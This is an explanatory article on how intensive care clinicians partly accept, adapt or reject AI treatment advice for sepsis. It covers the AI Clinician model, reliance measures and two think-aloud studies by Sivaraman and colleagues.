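# Partial reliance on AI advice in complex clinical decisions

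## What does it mean to rely on part of an AI recommendation?

Partial reliance on AI advice means following some components of a recommendation while changing, rejecting or postponing others. A component is any part of a plan that a person could accept on its own, such as the choice of drug, its dose or its timing. Most of the direct evidence on this behaviour comes from intensive care, mainly from the treatment of sepsis. In a typical case, a patient has low blood pressure, and a decision-support system recommends immediately starting both intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure mainly by narrowing blood vessels. The doctor gives the fluid but holds back the vasopressor, planning to add it only if the patient's blood pressure has not responded in a couple of hours.

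A clinician who weighs the components of an AI recommendation against her own assessment and settles on an intermediate plan has neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) call this "negotiation", though the term does not imply a dialogue with the AI.

### Sepsis, and why the best treatment is often unknown

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection. There are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year, according to the international treatment guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026). In septic shock the circulation also fails, and the risk of death is higher. Low blood pressure deprives the organs of blood, and doctors have two main ways to raise it. Fluid, usually a salt solution called a crystalloid, fills the circulation. Norepinephrine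 (also called noradrenaline), the usual first vasopressor, acts on the blood vessels. According to *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*, it restores their resistance and moves blood out of the veins and back towards the heart.

Fluid and vasopressors can both do harm. Too little fluid leaves the organs short of blood, and too much overloads the patient. Giving a vasopressor exposes him to a powerful drug that he may not have needed if fluid alone would have corrected his blood pressure quickly.

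The guideline panel suggests giving fluid first, then a vasopressor if the low blood pressure persists. It rates the evidence for this as very low certainty and says that patients in unstable shock may warrant both at once, case by case. So the doctor in the example is following the panel's default, while the AI's plan resembles the exception. The trials do not show whether the doctor or the AI is right. Prescott and colleagues cite two small single-centre trials in which early low-dose norepinephrine was associated with less fluid use and fewer early deaths, and a multicentre trial, CLOVERS, that found no difference in 90-day mortality between earlier and later vasopressors. Five more randomised trials are under way.

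Treatment options are in equipoise when the evidence does not show one to be better than another. SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), the Society of Critical Care Medicine's listing of the same recommendations, includes a clear example. For patients who have already had 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram and whose organs still get too little blood, the panel suggests "either a liberal or a restrictive" approach to further fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital. The panel uses such either/or wording when it judges two approaches equal on everything it considers, including benefit, harm, cost and patients' values. Vasopressor timing is close to equipoise, but the panel leans towards one order.

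Equipoise can also apply to one part of a plan but not another. "Start norepinephrine now" recommends both a drug and a time to start it. The panel has high-certainty evidence for norepinephrine over dopamine, an older alternative, but only very low-certainty evidence on when to start. A doctor could accept the AI's choice of drug without hesitation and still have good reason to decide the timing herself.

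Even if we knew which treatment worked better on average, we would still be uncertain which was best for an individual patient. Trials compare groups, but each patient gets only one plan, and nobody sees how they would have done on the other. A patient may die after a good decision or recover after a poor one. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of AI information in sepsis care, notes that some treatment strategies are associated with lower mortality, so some decisions are better than others, but clinicians cannot necessarily tell which ones at the time.

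Developers can usually check a diagnostic system's findings, such as cancer on a radiograph, against a known answer or expert readers' labels, and the user either agrees with the finding or doesn't. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that treatment involves a wider range of options and decisions at several points in time. Each treatment also changes the patient's condition before the doctor's next decision. Some diagnoses are harder to check, such as sepsis, which no single test confirms and which the guideline classifies as definite, probable, possible or unlikely. Still, a diagnosis generally has a reference answer, even if only later, while a choice between fluid and a vasopressor for one particular patient generally never gets one.

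### How the AI Clinician arrives at a recommendation

Much of the research on AI advice in sepsis uses the AI Clinician, a system described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). It uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which software learns from rewards and penalties which action to choose in each situation. Its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 past admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital, so it treated no patients while it learned.

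They first divided each patient's record into four-hour periods, each described by 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values and age. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar periods into 750 patient states. From then on, the model represents a patient in a given period only by one of these states.

The developers simplified treatment in a similar way. They reduced it to two numbers per period, the total volume of fluid and the highest dose of vasopressor. Each number falls into one of five levels. The lowest level is zero, and the other four divide the doses clinicians had given into quarters. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor make 25 combinations. The top level for fluid starts at about 530 millilitres over four hours.

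The next step links treatment to outcome. For every state and every combination, the developers counted which states patients moved to next, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. The counts give a probability, T(s′, s, a), that a patient in state s who receives combination a will be in state s′ one period later. A trajectory that ends in survival earns +100 points and one that ends in death earns −100. The estimated value of a combination in a given state is then

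Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over all possible next states. R(s′) is the reward on reaching the next state, and V(s′) is the value of carrying on from there under the model's current rules for choosing treatment. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so an outcome ten periods away counts for about 90% of an immediate one. The algorithm begins with random rules, computes the values, switches each state to its best-valued combination and repeats until nothing changes. The recommendation for a patient is the combination with the highest Q in his present state.

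The model assigns a value to each pair of doses, not to the fluid and the vasopressor separately. A doctor who gives the recommended fluid but withholds the recommended vasopressor has therefore chosen a different one of the 25 combinations, rather than half of the recommended action. The estimated value of that combination may be close to the best one or far below it, and if clinicians rarely chose it for patients in that state, the model has no estimate for it. All the values are also estimated from what clinicians did in the past, not from patients whose doctors followed the system, so the combination with the highest estimated value is not necessarily the correct one.

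The system also has less information than the doctor. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) observe in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that some fluid losses never reach the electronic record, and that the system might suggest more fluid for a patient when a clinician can see that the patient already has too much. A doctor who refuses the fluid for that reason has little cause to reject the vasopressor advice, which might still be worth following. Habli, Lawton and Porter also note that the model ignores the patient's earlier states, so it could recommend an abrupt change in vasopressor dose that goes against usual practice. A doctor might agree with the direction of such a change but make it gradually.

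### The binary model of reliance

Most experiments on AI advice use a simpler model, binary reliance, in which a person accepts or rejects a recommendation as a whole. The set-up comes from research on human advice, where a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides what to do. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts that studies of AI adopted this set-up with the AI as advisor, typically a system that predicts a single label. A label such as "malignant" has no components, so participants could only accept or reject it whole.

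*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 empirical studies, gives the standard definitions. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when the person can tell correct advice from incorrect and acts accordingly. The review distinguishes reliance from trust, which is an attitude. A doctor may distrust a system and still use it because she has to.

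A finer version of the model also records what the person had decided before the advice arrived. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes:

| First decision | AI advice | After the advice, the person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | keeps the decision | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | changes it | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | changes it | Correct AI reliance |
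| Wrong | Right | keeps it | Incorrect self-reliance, a form of under-reliance |

Recording the first decision is an improvement because it distinguishes people whom the advice swayed from people who already agreed with it. The doctor in the sepsis example might well have given fluid first without the AI. But every row of the table depends on knowing the right answer, which nobody knows for her patient.

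*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) partly addresses this difficulty by changing how reliance is judged. It calls the usual standard outcome-graded, because reliance is judged by whether the advice proved correct. Under the alternative, strategy-graded standard, relying on the AI is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the human, whatever happens afterwards. A patient's death therefore does not turn a sound decision into over-reliance. Someone must still estimate whether the AI or the human would do better, which is hard for sepsis treatment. The strategy-graded standard helps when the correct answer is unknown, but it still assumes that the clinician either accepts or rejects the advice as a whole, so it does not cover accepting only part of it.

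When an AI recommendation has several parts, a person can over-rely on one and under-rely on another in the same decision. Suppose an AI recommends fluid and a vasopressor for a patient with sepsis, and the doctor gives the fluid but withholds the vasopressor. If the patient was already fluid-overloaded and needed the vasopressor, she over-relied on the advice about fluid and under-relied on the advice about the vasopressor. A single judgment of her reliance on the whole plan can't record both errors.

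### How much, in which cases, and when

When we call a recommendation "accepted," we are describing how much of the advice the person follows, in which cases she follows it, and when.

Partial reliance means following some of an AI recommendation but not all of it. A clinician may accept one recommended treatment and reject the other, or prescribe a recommended drug at a lower dose. Research on numerical estimates already allows for partial reliance, because a person who guesses 100 and is then advised 200 can settle on 150. A treatment plan is harder to place on one scale. Halving the recommended fluid and omitting the recommended vasopressor are both partial reliance, but they result in different plans with different risks.

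Conditional reliance means that how far a clinician follows the advice depends on the case. It need not be partial. Suppose Dr Adams adopts the AI's entire plan when she is unsure and none of it when she is confident. Her reliance is conditional, but she never follows only part of a plan. Reliance can also be partial without being conditional, as when Dr Berg adopts the AI's fluid dose and disregards its vasopressor dose for every patient.

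Simple counts can hide the difference between Dr Adams and Dr Berg. Suppose each doctor has ten patients, the AI recommends a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose for each patient, and Dr Adams is unsure about five of hers. Both doctors then follow 10 of 20 components. If only whole plans count, Dr Adams accepted five of ten and Dr Berg accepted none. If following any part of a plan counts as acceptance, Dr Adams still accepted five, but Dr Berg accepted all ten. The doctors also need different help. Dr Adams needs to know whether her uncertainty is a good guide to when the AI does better than she does, and Dr Berg needs to know whether he is wrong about the vasopressor advice.

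The binary model handles questions of timing worst. The doctor in the opening example decided to give fluid immediately and add the vasopressor later if the patient's blood pressure stayed low. Suppose a researcher compares her treatment with the AI Clinician's recommendation over one four-hour period, using only the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose. If the pressure stays low and she starts the drug after two hours, she appears to have accepted the whole recommendation, provided the doses match. If the pressure recovers, she never gives the drug and appears to have rejected half the recommendation, even though she made the same decision in both cases.

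Waiting also shows the doctor how the blood pressure responds to fluid, information that was not available when the AI made its recommendation. A doctor who starts the vasopressor two hours later may be acting more on that response than on the AI's advice, even though her treatment now matches the recommendation.

The "if" in her plan refers to what happens later to the same patient. It is easily confused with conditional reliance, which refers to differences between patients. A doctor who waits two hours before giving any patient a vasopressor relies on the advice partially and unconditionally. One who waits when the patient is stable, but starts both treatments at once in unstable shock, relies on it conditionally, partially for the stable patients and completely for the others.

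## What did intensive care clinicians do with AI treatment advice?

In 2023 Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatments for four patients with sepsis. The clinicians received AI advice for three of the patients. The term "negotiation" comes from this study, in which half of the clinicians sometimes followed one part of the advice but not another. They did this in only a minority of decisions, and the researchers coded most decisions as not influenced by the AI.

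### Four patients and four displays

All 24 participants worked in one large academic hospital system in the eastern United States. Fifteen were attending physicians, the most senior clinicians in the unit. Three were fellows, who are doctors still training in intensive care. Six were advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, who also make their own decisions about sepsis treatment. Each joined a Zoom session of 20 to 50 minutes.

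The advice was real output from the AI Clinician, which the researchers rebuilt using a newer version of its developers' database, with 18,143 patients. They introduced it as "Sepsis-AI" in case anyone knew the original. The cases came from real patients, with invented names and a short invented background note that didn't help in choosing a treatment. Participants could look through each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, ventilator settings and earlier treatments. They then decided, separately for fluid and vasopressor, whether to start or increase it, stop or reduce it, or leave it alone. The AI recommended exact doses, but participants recorded only which of these three options they chose.

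Nobody could establish whether the AI's advice was correct, so the researchers chose cases by looking for moments when the AI recommended a different strategy from the one clinicians had most often chosen for past patients whom the model put in the same state.

| Patient | AI recommendation | Treatment the patient actually received | Most common choice of attendings without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
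| Woman, 76, on a ventilator, low blood pressure | Fluid unchanged, vasopressor up | Fluid up, vasopressor unchanged | Fluid up, vasopressor unchanged |
| Woman, 39, diabetes and poor kidney function, had already received fluid | Fluid up, vasopressor up | Fluid up, vasopressor unchanged | Fluid up, vasopressor unchanged |
| Man, 74, heart failure, on a ventilator and a high vasopressor dose | Fluid up, vasopressor down | Fluid up, vasopressor down | Fluid up, vasopressor down |
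| Woman, 63, low blood pressure, had already received both treatments | Fluid up, vasopressor unchanged | Fluid unchanged, vasopressor up | Fluid up, vasopressor unchanged |

As the table shows, advice that departed from past practice sometimes matched what the study's own attendings wanted to do. For the 74-year-old man and the 63-year-old woman, the AI recommended exactly what most attendings chose without it.

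The researchers randomised the order of the patients but not the displays. Every participant treated the first patient without AI. For the second patient, the screen showed a plain text recommendation. For the third, it added a "Feature Explanation", a chart of the five measurements that contributed most to the model's classification of the patient. For the fourth, participants saw "Alternative Treatments", a chart of five possible plans ranked by the model's estimate of their value, with colours showing how often past clinicians had chosen each one. The fixed order let participants get used to the tool gradually, but any difference between displays could also come from practice, tiredness or familiarity with the tool.

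The Feature Explanation chart showed why the model had sorted a patient into a particular state, which was the first half of its work, but not why the recommended treatment suited that state. One attending wondered why low blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, should favour fluid over a vasopressor. The chart did not explain this, and the attending went against the advice.

### Ignore, Negotiate, Consider and Trust

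Two members of the research team coded the transcripts for 23 decision-making behaviours. The team then grouped participants whose codes looked similar and found four patterns. The last column of the table below gives the decisions that remain after subtracting those that were unaffected or wholly changed.

| Pattern | Participants | Decisions with AI | Unaffected by the AI | Changed to match the whole recommendation | Influenced in part |
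|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 36 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Consider | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Trust | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 24 | 72 | 45 | 12 | 15 |

The seven clinicians in the Ignore group based their decisions on their own assessment of the patient. In three of their 21 decisions they never mentioned the AI's recommendation, although it was on the screen. More often they criticised it and kept to their own plan. One attending turned down both a vasopressor and a small amount of fluid, reasoning that the patient's high blood sugar was probably making her lose a lot of fluid in her urine.

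"Ignore" is a slightly misleading name, because the advice could still affect how these clinicians felt. Some were reassured when it matched their own view. More often it differed, and made them doubt a decision that they then made anyway. One said the recommendation had made them think more than usual about vasopressors, in a case where they would normally have chosen fluid automatically.

Clinicians in the Consider group either handed the decision to the AI or made it themselves. One attending found a patient's signs hard to read, with slightly low blood pressure but an improving heart rate, and agreed to do whatever the AI recommended. The same attending dismissed the AI's vasopressor dose for another patient without hesitation. Like Dr Adams in the earlier example, these clinicians relied on the AI conditionally but never partially. Previous research had led Sivaraman and colleagues to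 expect most clinicians to behave this way, but only three of the 24 did.

The AI influenced at least part of every decision made by the two clinicians in the Trust group, but they followed the whole recommendation in only three of their six decisions. The researchers defined this group by its behaviour, so "reliance" would be a more exact word than "trust". One of the clinicians made a decision by reasoning that a higher score on the Alternative Treatments chart meant better outcomes. The scores were only the model's estimates, so the clinician gave them too much weight.

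The remaining twelve participants, the negotiators, were the largest group. Half of their 36 decisions showed no influence from the AI. In six others they changed their plan to match the recommendation completely, and in twelve the influence was partial. A negotiator in this study is therefore someone who sometimes follows part of the advice. Half of the participants were negotiators, but across all four groups the AI partly influenced 15 of 72 decisions, or about one in five. When the AI did influence a decision, its influence was partial slightly more often than complete, by 15 decisions to 12.

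### Accepting a treatment, a dose or a time

Some negotiators accepted the AI's advice on one treatment and rejected it on the other. One advanced practice provider at first agreed to start a vasopressor, as the AI recommended, then rechecked the record and noticed that the patient had received no fluid. The provider kept the vasopressor and added some fluid, which the AI had not recommended.

Other clinicians considered the dose the AI recommended. One attending, who already agreed with the AI's general plan for a patient, was happy to use its recommendation for how much fluid to give. The attending explained that judging the amount is a hard part of intensive care, and that using the recommendation meant one less decision to make.

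The case closest to the opening example involved timing. An attending did not object to the AI's small dose of norepinephrine but preferred to give fluid first and add the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. Another attending delayed fluid after seeing the AI's recommendation for a vasopressor.

The frequency of each kind of division is less clear, because the study's text and its chart of coded decisions give different numbers. According to the text, negotiators agreed with the AI about fluid or about the vasopressor, but not both, in 14 of their 36 decisions. The chart shows nine such decisions, six in which they accepted only the fluid advice and three in which they accepted only the vasopressor advice. For doses, the text says that negotiators engaged with the recommended amount in 12 decisions and rejected it in most of them. The chart shows six such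 decisions, and negotiators accepted the amount in four and rejected it in two.

Part of the gap probably arises because the numbers count different things. The chart allows for at most 12 partly influenced decisions among the negotiators, so unless one of the counts is wrong, at least two of the 14 decisions must have been cases where the clinician's own plan happened to match half of the recommendation, rather than the AI persuading them. A clinician can also comment on a dose without being influenced by it. The chart's categories overlap too. It records 23 instances of influence in the 18 decisions that the AI affected, because a clinician could accept a treatment and object to its dose in the same decision. Adding up the entries for treatment, dose and timing would therefore count some decisions twice.

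The lean towards fluid advice in the chart is based on only nine decisions, but *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in a larger experiment. Physicians tended to accept the AI's plan for fluid and adjust its plan for vasopressors.

Some of the disagreement about doses and timing stemmed more from how the model handles treatment than from the patient. Its fluid levels were low, probably because past clinicians gave little fluid in most four-hour periods. The third level was 75 millilitres over four hours. International guidelines suggest an initial 30 millilitres per kilogram, or about two litres for a 70-kilogram person. One attending compared the AI's dose to sprinkling water on the patient. A clinician could agree with giving fluid but still find the AI's amount absurd.

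The four-hour period caused a similar problem. Participants thought it suited reviews of a patient's progress and decisions about stable patients, but several would not commit to a riskier treatment for that long. They wanted to give some fluid, check its effect after an hour or two and then decide what to do next. This postponed their agreement with the AI, which could cancel the benefit of its recommendation if that benefit came mainly from acting early.

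### How negotiators decided which part to follow

In 12 of their 36 decisions, negotiators used the severity of the patient's condition to judge how far to reconsider their plan. They were more open to advice that contradicted them when the patient looked stable than when the patient seemed to be getting worse. One fellow, working alone, would have tried fluid first but was comfortable giving the vasopressor that the AI recommended, because the choice was "a coin toss anyway". A clinician who really does think the options are equal loses little by following the AI, and doing so is weak evidence of whether they found the advice convincing.

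Negotiators also used the charts as evidence about the patient more than other participants did. One attending planned to restart a vasopressor until the Alternative Treatments chart showed that few clinicians had done so in similar cases. The attending gave fluid instead, in line with the AI's recommendation. The AI's contribution here is hard to tell because the chart combined the model's estimates with a record of what other clinicians had done, and the attending mentioned the record. Three participants worried that this record would steer inexperienced clinicians towards common mistakes.

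Guidelines could make clinicians doubt the AI. While making their decisions, eight participants said they expected it to follow the standard sequence of fluid first, then vasopressors, and some took a departure from that sequence as a sign that the AI was wrong. One advanced practice provider saw the high score for a plan with a vasopressor and no fluid, but still felt bound by training to try fluid first. Others compared the AI's advice with their own practice. A few already thought their colleagues gave too much fluid, so they gave little weight to an AI that had learned from those colleagues' decisions.

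### Why agreement with the AI barely changed

Final choices alone would not have shown most of this behaviour. With AI advice, participants chose the same direction as the AI for both treatments in about 42% of decisions (about 30 of 72), whichever display they saw. Without advice, their choices matched the AI's in 33% (about 8 of 24). Two more matches among the unaided decisions would have eliminated the difference. There was also no clear effect when a match on either treatment counted as agreement.

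The 42% is also a poor measure of the AI's influence. The researchers coded participants as changing their plan to match the whole recommendation in only 12 decisions. The other 18 or so complete matches seem to have come from clinicians who would have chosen that plan anyway.

The choice of patients explains much of this. The AI agreed with the attendings' most common unaided choice for two patients, but not for the 76-year-old and 39-year-old women. Participants departed from the attendings' choice in 36 of the 72 decisions made with AI, and only six of those 36, all about the two women, matched the AI completely. About 24 of the 30 complete matches were for the two patients on whom the AI and the attendings agreed.

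Without AI, 63% of decisions matched the attendings' most common choice, compared with only 50% with AI. The advice may have swayed clinicians away from the typical choice, but few of the decisions that departed from it matched the AI's plan. Sivaraman and colleagues suspected that differences between individual clinicians lay behind the roughly constant overall rate of agreement with the AI. They looked for those differences in the transcripts, which led them to identify negotiation.

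The fall from 63% to 50% is weak evidence that the advice swayed anyone. The standard was the attendings' "most common choice" when deciding without AI in this same study. Each of the 15 attendings made one such decision, so the standard for each patient was based on fewer than four attendings on average. Those decisions count towards the 63% and will tend to agree with a standard derived from them, so some fall was likely even if the AI had no effect.

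Recording only the direction of each treatment decision also hid differences between clinicians' plans. One attending wanted to give fluid and add norepinephrine later if necessary, which looks identical on the study's form to a plan from a doctor who rejects the vasopressor outright. A clinician who follows the AI's recommendation to give fluid but multiplies the dose by ten counts as agreeing with it. Only the spoken reasoning distinguishes these cases. An overall percentage also averages the seven clinicians whom the AI never influenced with the two whom it influenced every time.

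### What the explanations changed

The explanations had a clearer effect on participants' ratings of the AI than on their treatment choices. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the Feature Explanation than with text alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positively. Neither rating differed significantly between the Alternative Treatments chart and text alone. Participants' confidence in their treatment choices also did not differ significantly between displays, even though they reported that the explanations helped their confidence.

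Participants found cases harder when the screen showed more information, rating them 1.08 points more difficult with the Alternative Treatments chart than without AI. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave clinicians more to consider, especially when a chart conflicted with their own understanding of the patient. One attending had assumed that the AI was using central venous pressure, which is measured in a large vein near the heart, and then had to work out why the chart featured blood urea nitrogen instead. This extra effort might help a clinician who had overlooked a good option, but it is wasted if the clinician was never going to change the plan.

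The fixed order of displays weakens all these comparisons. Participants always saw the text recommendation when the AI was new to them and the Alternative Treatments chart at the end of the session. They may have grown more comfortable with the AI, or more tired, for reasons unrelated to the charts.

Negotiators rated the usefulness of the advice at 4.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.8 among the other participants. They may have found it more useful because they could take only the good parts of a recommendation. But people who already found the AI useful may also have been more willing to use some of its advice, and seven of the twelve other participants had ignored it. The ratings do not show that negotiating led to better treatment, although Sivaraman and colleagues argue that negotiating comes closest to appropriate reliance when there is no clear right answer.

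### How far the findings extend

The study shows that experienced clinicians can accept some parts of a real AI recommendation and not others. Its numbers are a poor guide to how often this would happen on a hospital ward, because the researchers deliberately looked for unusual advice, and a clinician who already agrees with a recommendation has nothing to negotiate. If a tool mostly repeated standard practice, the same clinicians would probably accept its advice in full more often and negotiate less.

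We also cannot treat the four patterns as stable types of clinician. The researchers assigned each person to a group based on three decisions, and a single different response could have moved someone from Consider to Negotiate. The patterns also come from the same transcripts they describe, so they need testing on new participants. Thinking aloud captures only the influences that people notice and mention, and explaining a decision to a researcher may encourage people to deliberate more than they could on a busy night shift.

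Seniority had no visible connection with the patterns. Five of the seven people in the Ignore group were attendings, as were both people in the Trust group, but attendings were also the majority of the sample. This counts against the idea that senior doctors dismiss AI and juniors obey it, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience.

Participants also lacked information they would normally have. They saw roughly what the AI saw, and eleven of them said they would want to examine the patient or collect more data before going further, for instance by using ultrasound or by raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responds to the extra blood returning to the heart. One attending would have used these tests to settle a disagreement with the AI about how much fluid to give. With a real patient, the results might have led clinicians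 to accept advice they rejected in the study, or to abandon a compromise that had seemed sensible.

The clinicians' reluctance may partly reflect the particular AI. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* recounts criticism that early treatment models recommended nonsensical actions and systematically recommended too little treatment for patients with more severe sepsis. The 2023 study has no measure of decision quality that would show whether clinicians who rejected part of the AI's advice were rejecting a bad component or a good one. In their 2026 paper, Sivaraman and colleagues count this earlier study among those that measured acceptance of AI advice regardless of whether the advice was good.

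Clinicians might accept advice more fully from a better-validated system. Several participants said they would decide how far to trust a tool from the published evidence before using it, and some wanted a randomised trial showing that it improved care. But participants also agreed that evidence about the model's overall quality would not replace their own judgment of an individual patient. If they behaved as they predicted, they would still change parts of the recommendations from a tool they trusted.

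## How do clinicians reason when several next steps are plausible?

When several treatments are defensible, intensive care clinicians often take a small first step and let the patient's response guide the next one. They rarely compare complete plans. AI information can change what they do by raising an option they had not considered or making them doubt the one they had chosen, and much of this influence doesn't look like accepting or rejecting a recommendation.

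Medical educators use the term management reasoning for the thinking behind decisions about treatment, tests, monitoring and follow-up. In *Management Reasoning*, Cook, Stephenson and colleagues identified 12 features of it in ten staged videos of outpatient consultations, including choosing among several solutions and adjusting the plan afterwards. In *How postgraduate medical trainees conceptualise management reasoning*, Parsons, Morris and colleagues held focus groups with 28 senior trainees, who gave a similar account. The trainees described starting from a working diagnosis, setting out the options, fitting them to the patient and the situation, and then monitoring the result.

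But doctors do not always set out the options. In a second paper on the same videos, *Management reasoning scripts* (2022), Cook and colleagues describe "premature closure" on one treatment, such as reflexively choosing a standard drug for a patient with newly diagnosed high blood pressure. The videos showed staged outpatient visits, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in intensive care.

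### Six care teams and 25 physicians

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 study that Sivaraman also led, examines this reasoning in sepsis most closely. Two researchers first joined six intensive care teams on morning rounds at four hospitals in one academic system, then interviewed clinicians about the day's hardest cases. In the second part, 25 fellows from several institutions thought aloud while planning treatment for four real patients, whom the researchers chose because their cases were complex.

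Each fellow saw four patients, one without AI and three with different AI displays, out of seven displays the researchers had built. The fellows described their plans for fluid, vasopressors and diuretics (drugs that make the kidneys remove fluid) in their own words. The researchers could therefore record a plan such as "fluid now, vasopressor later if she doesn't respond" in full, whereas the 2023 study's three-option form had captured only the first half of such plans.

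The new model finds past patients who resemble the current one and displays what happened to them, whereas the AI Clinician assigns a value to each pair of doses and recommends the best. The researchers divided the records of 30,398 intensive care patients into four-hour steps and used half of the patients to train a neural network. The network was trained to reconstruct the original records from deliberately corrupted versions. In doing so, it learned to represent each patient's condition as a point in a space with many dimensions, where similar conditions lie close together.

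For a new patient, the model finds the 100 nearest points, and the displays show statistics on these neighbours. If 30 of the 100 died, the displayed risk of death is 30%. If 20 of the 100 received diuretics and four of those 20 died, the risk with diuretics is 20%.

Such figures are easy to understand, but they don't isolate the effect of a treatment. Doctors tend to withhold fluid and vasopressors from patients who look well, so neighbours who received neither may have survived because they were less ill. For two of the four patients, the AI rated giving neither treatment most favourably, and many fellows disagreed.

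The researchers call each separate piece of AI information a "reasoning cue". They tested eight:

| AI information | What it told the physician | Influence the researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent features | Up to three ways in which the patient resembled the neighbours | None |
| Unusual features | How the patient differed most from the neighbours | Drew attention to conflicting signs |
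| Risk score | How many neighbours died or later needed a vasopressor | High or low scores confirmed a plan; middling scores encouraged gathering more information |
| Risk by plan | Whether neighbours who received a given plan did better or worse | Settled a choice, or raised doubts about one |
| Frequency of a plan | How often clinicians had chosen it for the neighbours | Reassured when common, raised doubts when rare |
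| Consensus | Whether clinicians had chosen one plan for more than 60% of the neighbours | Settled a choice; a lack of consensus suggested that several plans were reasonable |
| Mention of a plan | Only that the option existed | Led physicians to consider it |
| Recommended plan | Which option came out best | Physicians adopted, adapted or rejected it |

Most displays combined several kinds of information, since a screen can't show the risk of a plan without mentioning the plan. The study therefore provides only weak evidence about the effect of any one kind. Only five or six fellows saw each display for each patient.

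### A patient for whom the AI mentioned diuretics

One of the patients, whom the researchers called Richard, was a man in his 70s on his third day in intensive care. He needed increasing amounts of oxygen, possibly because he had received too much fluid, and he was on more than one vasopressor. A diuretic might help his breathing, but it might also lower the blood pressure that the vasopressors were maintaining.

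Every AI display for Richard mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 fellows who saw a display, 12 considered starting a diuretic and nine gave it. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered it. One fellow said they would probably have watched and waited, but after seeing the option they noticed how much fluid Richard had accumulated and that his breathing was getting worse.

The difference between 12 of 19 and one of six is large, but the groups are small. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference could be due to chance. In addition to mentioning diuretics, some displays showed better outcomes among similar patients who had received them.

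Even fellows who had seen the option and then chosen it gave differing accounts of how the AI had affected them. Comparing them with fellows who had no AI can reveal an influence they did not notice or report.

The appendix in the full version of *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* follows one fellow's reasoning about Richard. The fellow first decided against more fluid because of Richard's heart failure and poor kidney function, and planned to stop his second vasopressor. The display had too few similar patients to make a prediction unless the fellow selected either fluid or a diuretic. The fellow tried diuretics, saw a lower predicted risk of death, and adopted them. The fellow then decided to keep both vasopressors, since there was no hurry to stop one.

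The AI's information about diuretics also changed the fellow's own plan for vasopressors, although the display showed no clear advantage in continuing them. The fellow had reconsidered the whole plan after changing one part of it. A researcher who scored each component separately would miss this connection.

Nobody knows whether the diuretic was a good idea. The doctors who treated Richard gave no fluid and continued his vasopressors, but their decision isn't a correct answer to grade the fellows against.

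### How AI information changed plans

Fellows second-guessed their plans most readily when they learned that few other clinicians had done the same. The researchers saw this lead fellows to reject a plan in four cases. One fellow wanted to stop a patient's fluid and give a diuretic, found that almost nobody had done so for similar patients, and looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid. A choice may be rare because it is dangerous, but it may also be rare because clinicians habitually do something else, or because the patients the model selected as similar differ from the current patient in some way that matters.

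Information about one treatment could also settle a decision about another. For a woman in her 80s, many fellows were undecided between fluid and a vasopressor. All those who saw a consensus among past clinicians gave fluid, because most of those clinicians had not given a vasopressor. But withholding a vasopressor does not have to mean giving fluid, and the doctors who had treated this patient gave her a diuretic.

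Fellows often adapted a recommended plan when it was more aggressive than their usual practice. The AI suggested adding a second vasopressor for a woman in her 60s whose blood pressure was low despite the first. Many fellows agreed that she might need it eventually, but one chose to give fluid first and add the drug only if she didn't respond. The researchers see this as similar to negotiation in the 2023 study. They used negotiation to classify people then, but now identify it in individual thoughts and plans.

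Rejecting the AI's plan could also help a fellow think. When the AI favoured giving neither fluid nor a vasopressor to a woman in her 50s, one fellow explained why she needed a vasopressor and, in doing so, arrived at a possible diagnosis of hepatorenal syndrome, in which severe liver disease causes the kidneys to fail. The researchers call this "justified rejection". The fellow's reasons may have been sound, but people can also find reasons against a recommendation after deciding they dislike it. Fellows often ignored outcome predictions when they could not explain them, and some of those predictions might have been right.

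Fellows sometimes used the AI's information to reach a conclusion opposite to the one it suggested. For the woman whose blood pressure stayed low on a vasopressor, one display flagged a history of heart valve disease, a reason to be careful with fluid. Her case notes, however, said that a recent heart scan had found no current valve disease. Four of the five fellows who saw the flag spent extra time on the conflict and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six fellows without AI gave her more than a litre. The flag made some fellows more willing to give fluid, an effect we would miss if we measured influence by agreement with the AI.

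Other displays led fellows to acknowledge equipoise. When the AI showed no significant difference in mortality between the vasopressor options for this same patient, some fellows felt free to follow their usual practice. Another fellow took the lack of consensus among past clinicians to mean that there was probably no single right answer and that they should just choose an option.

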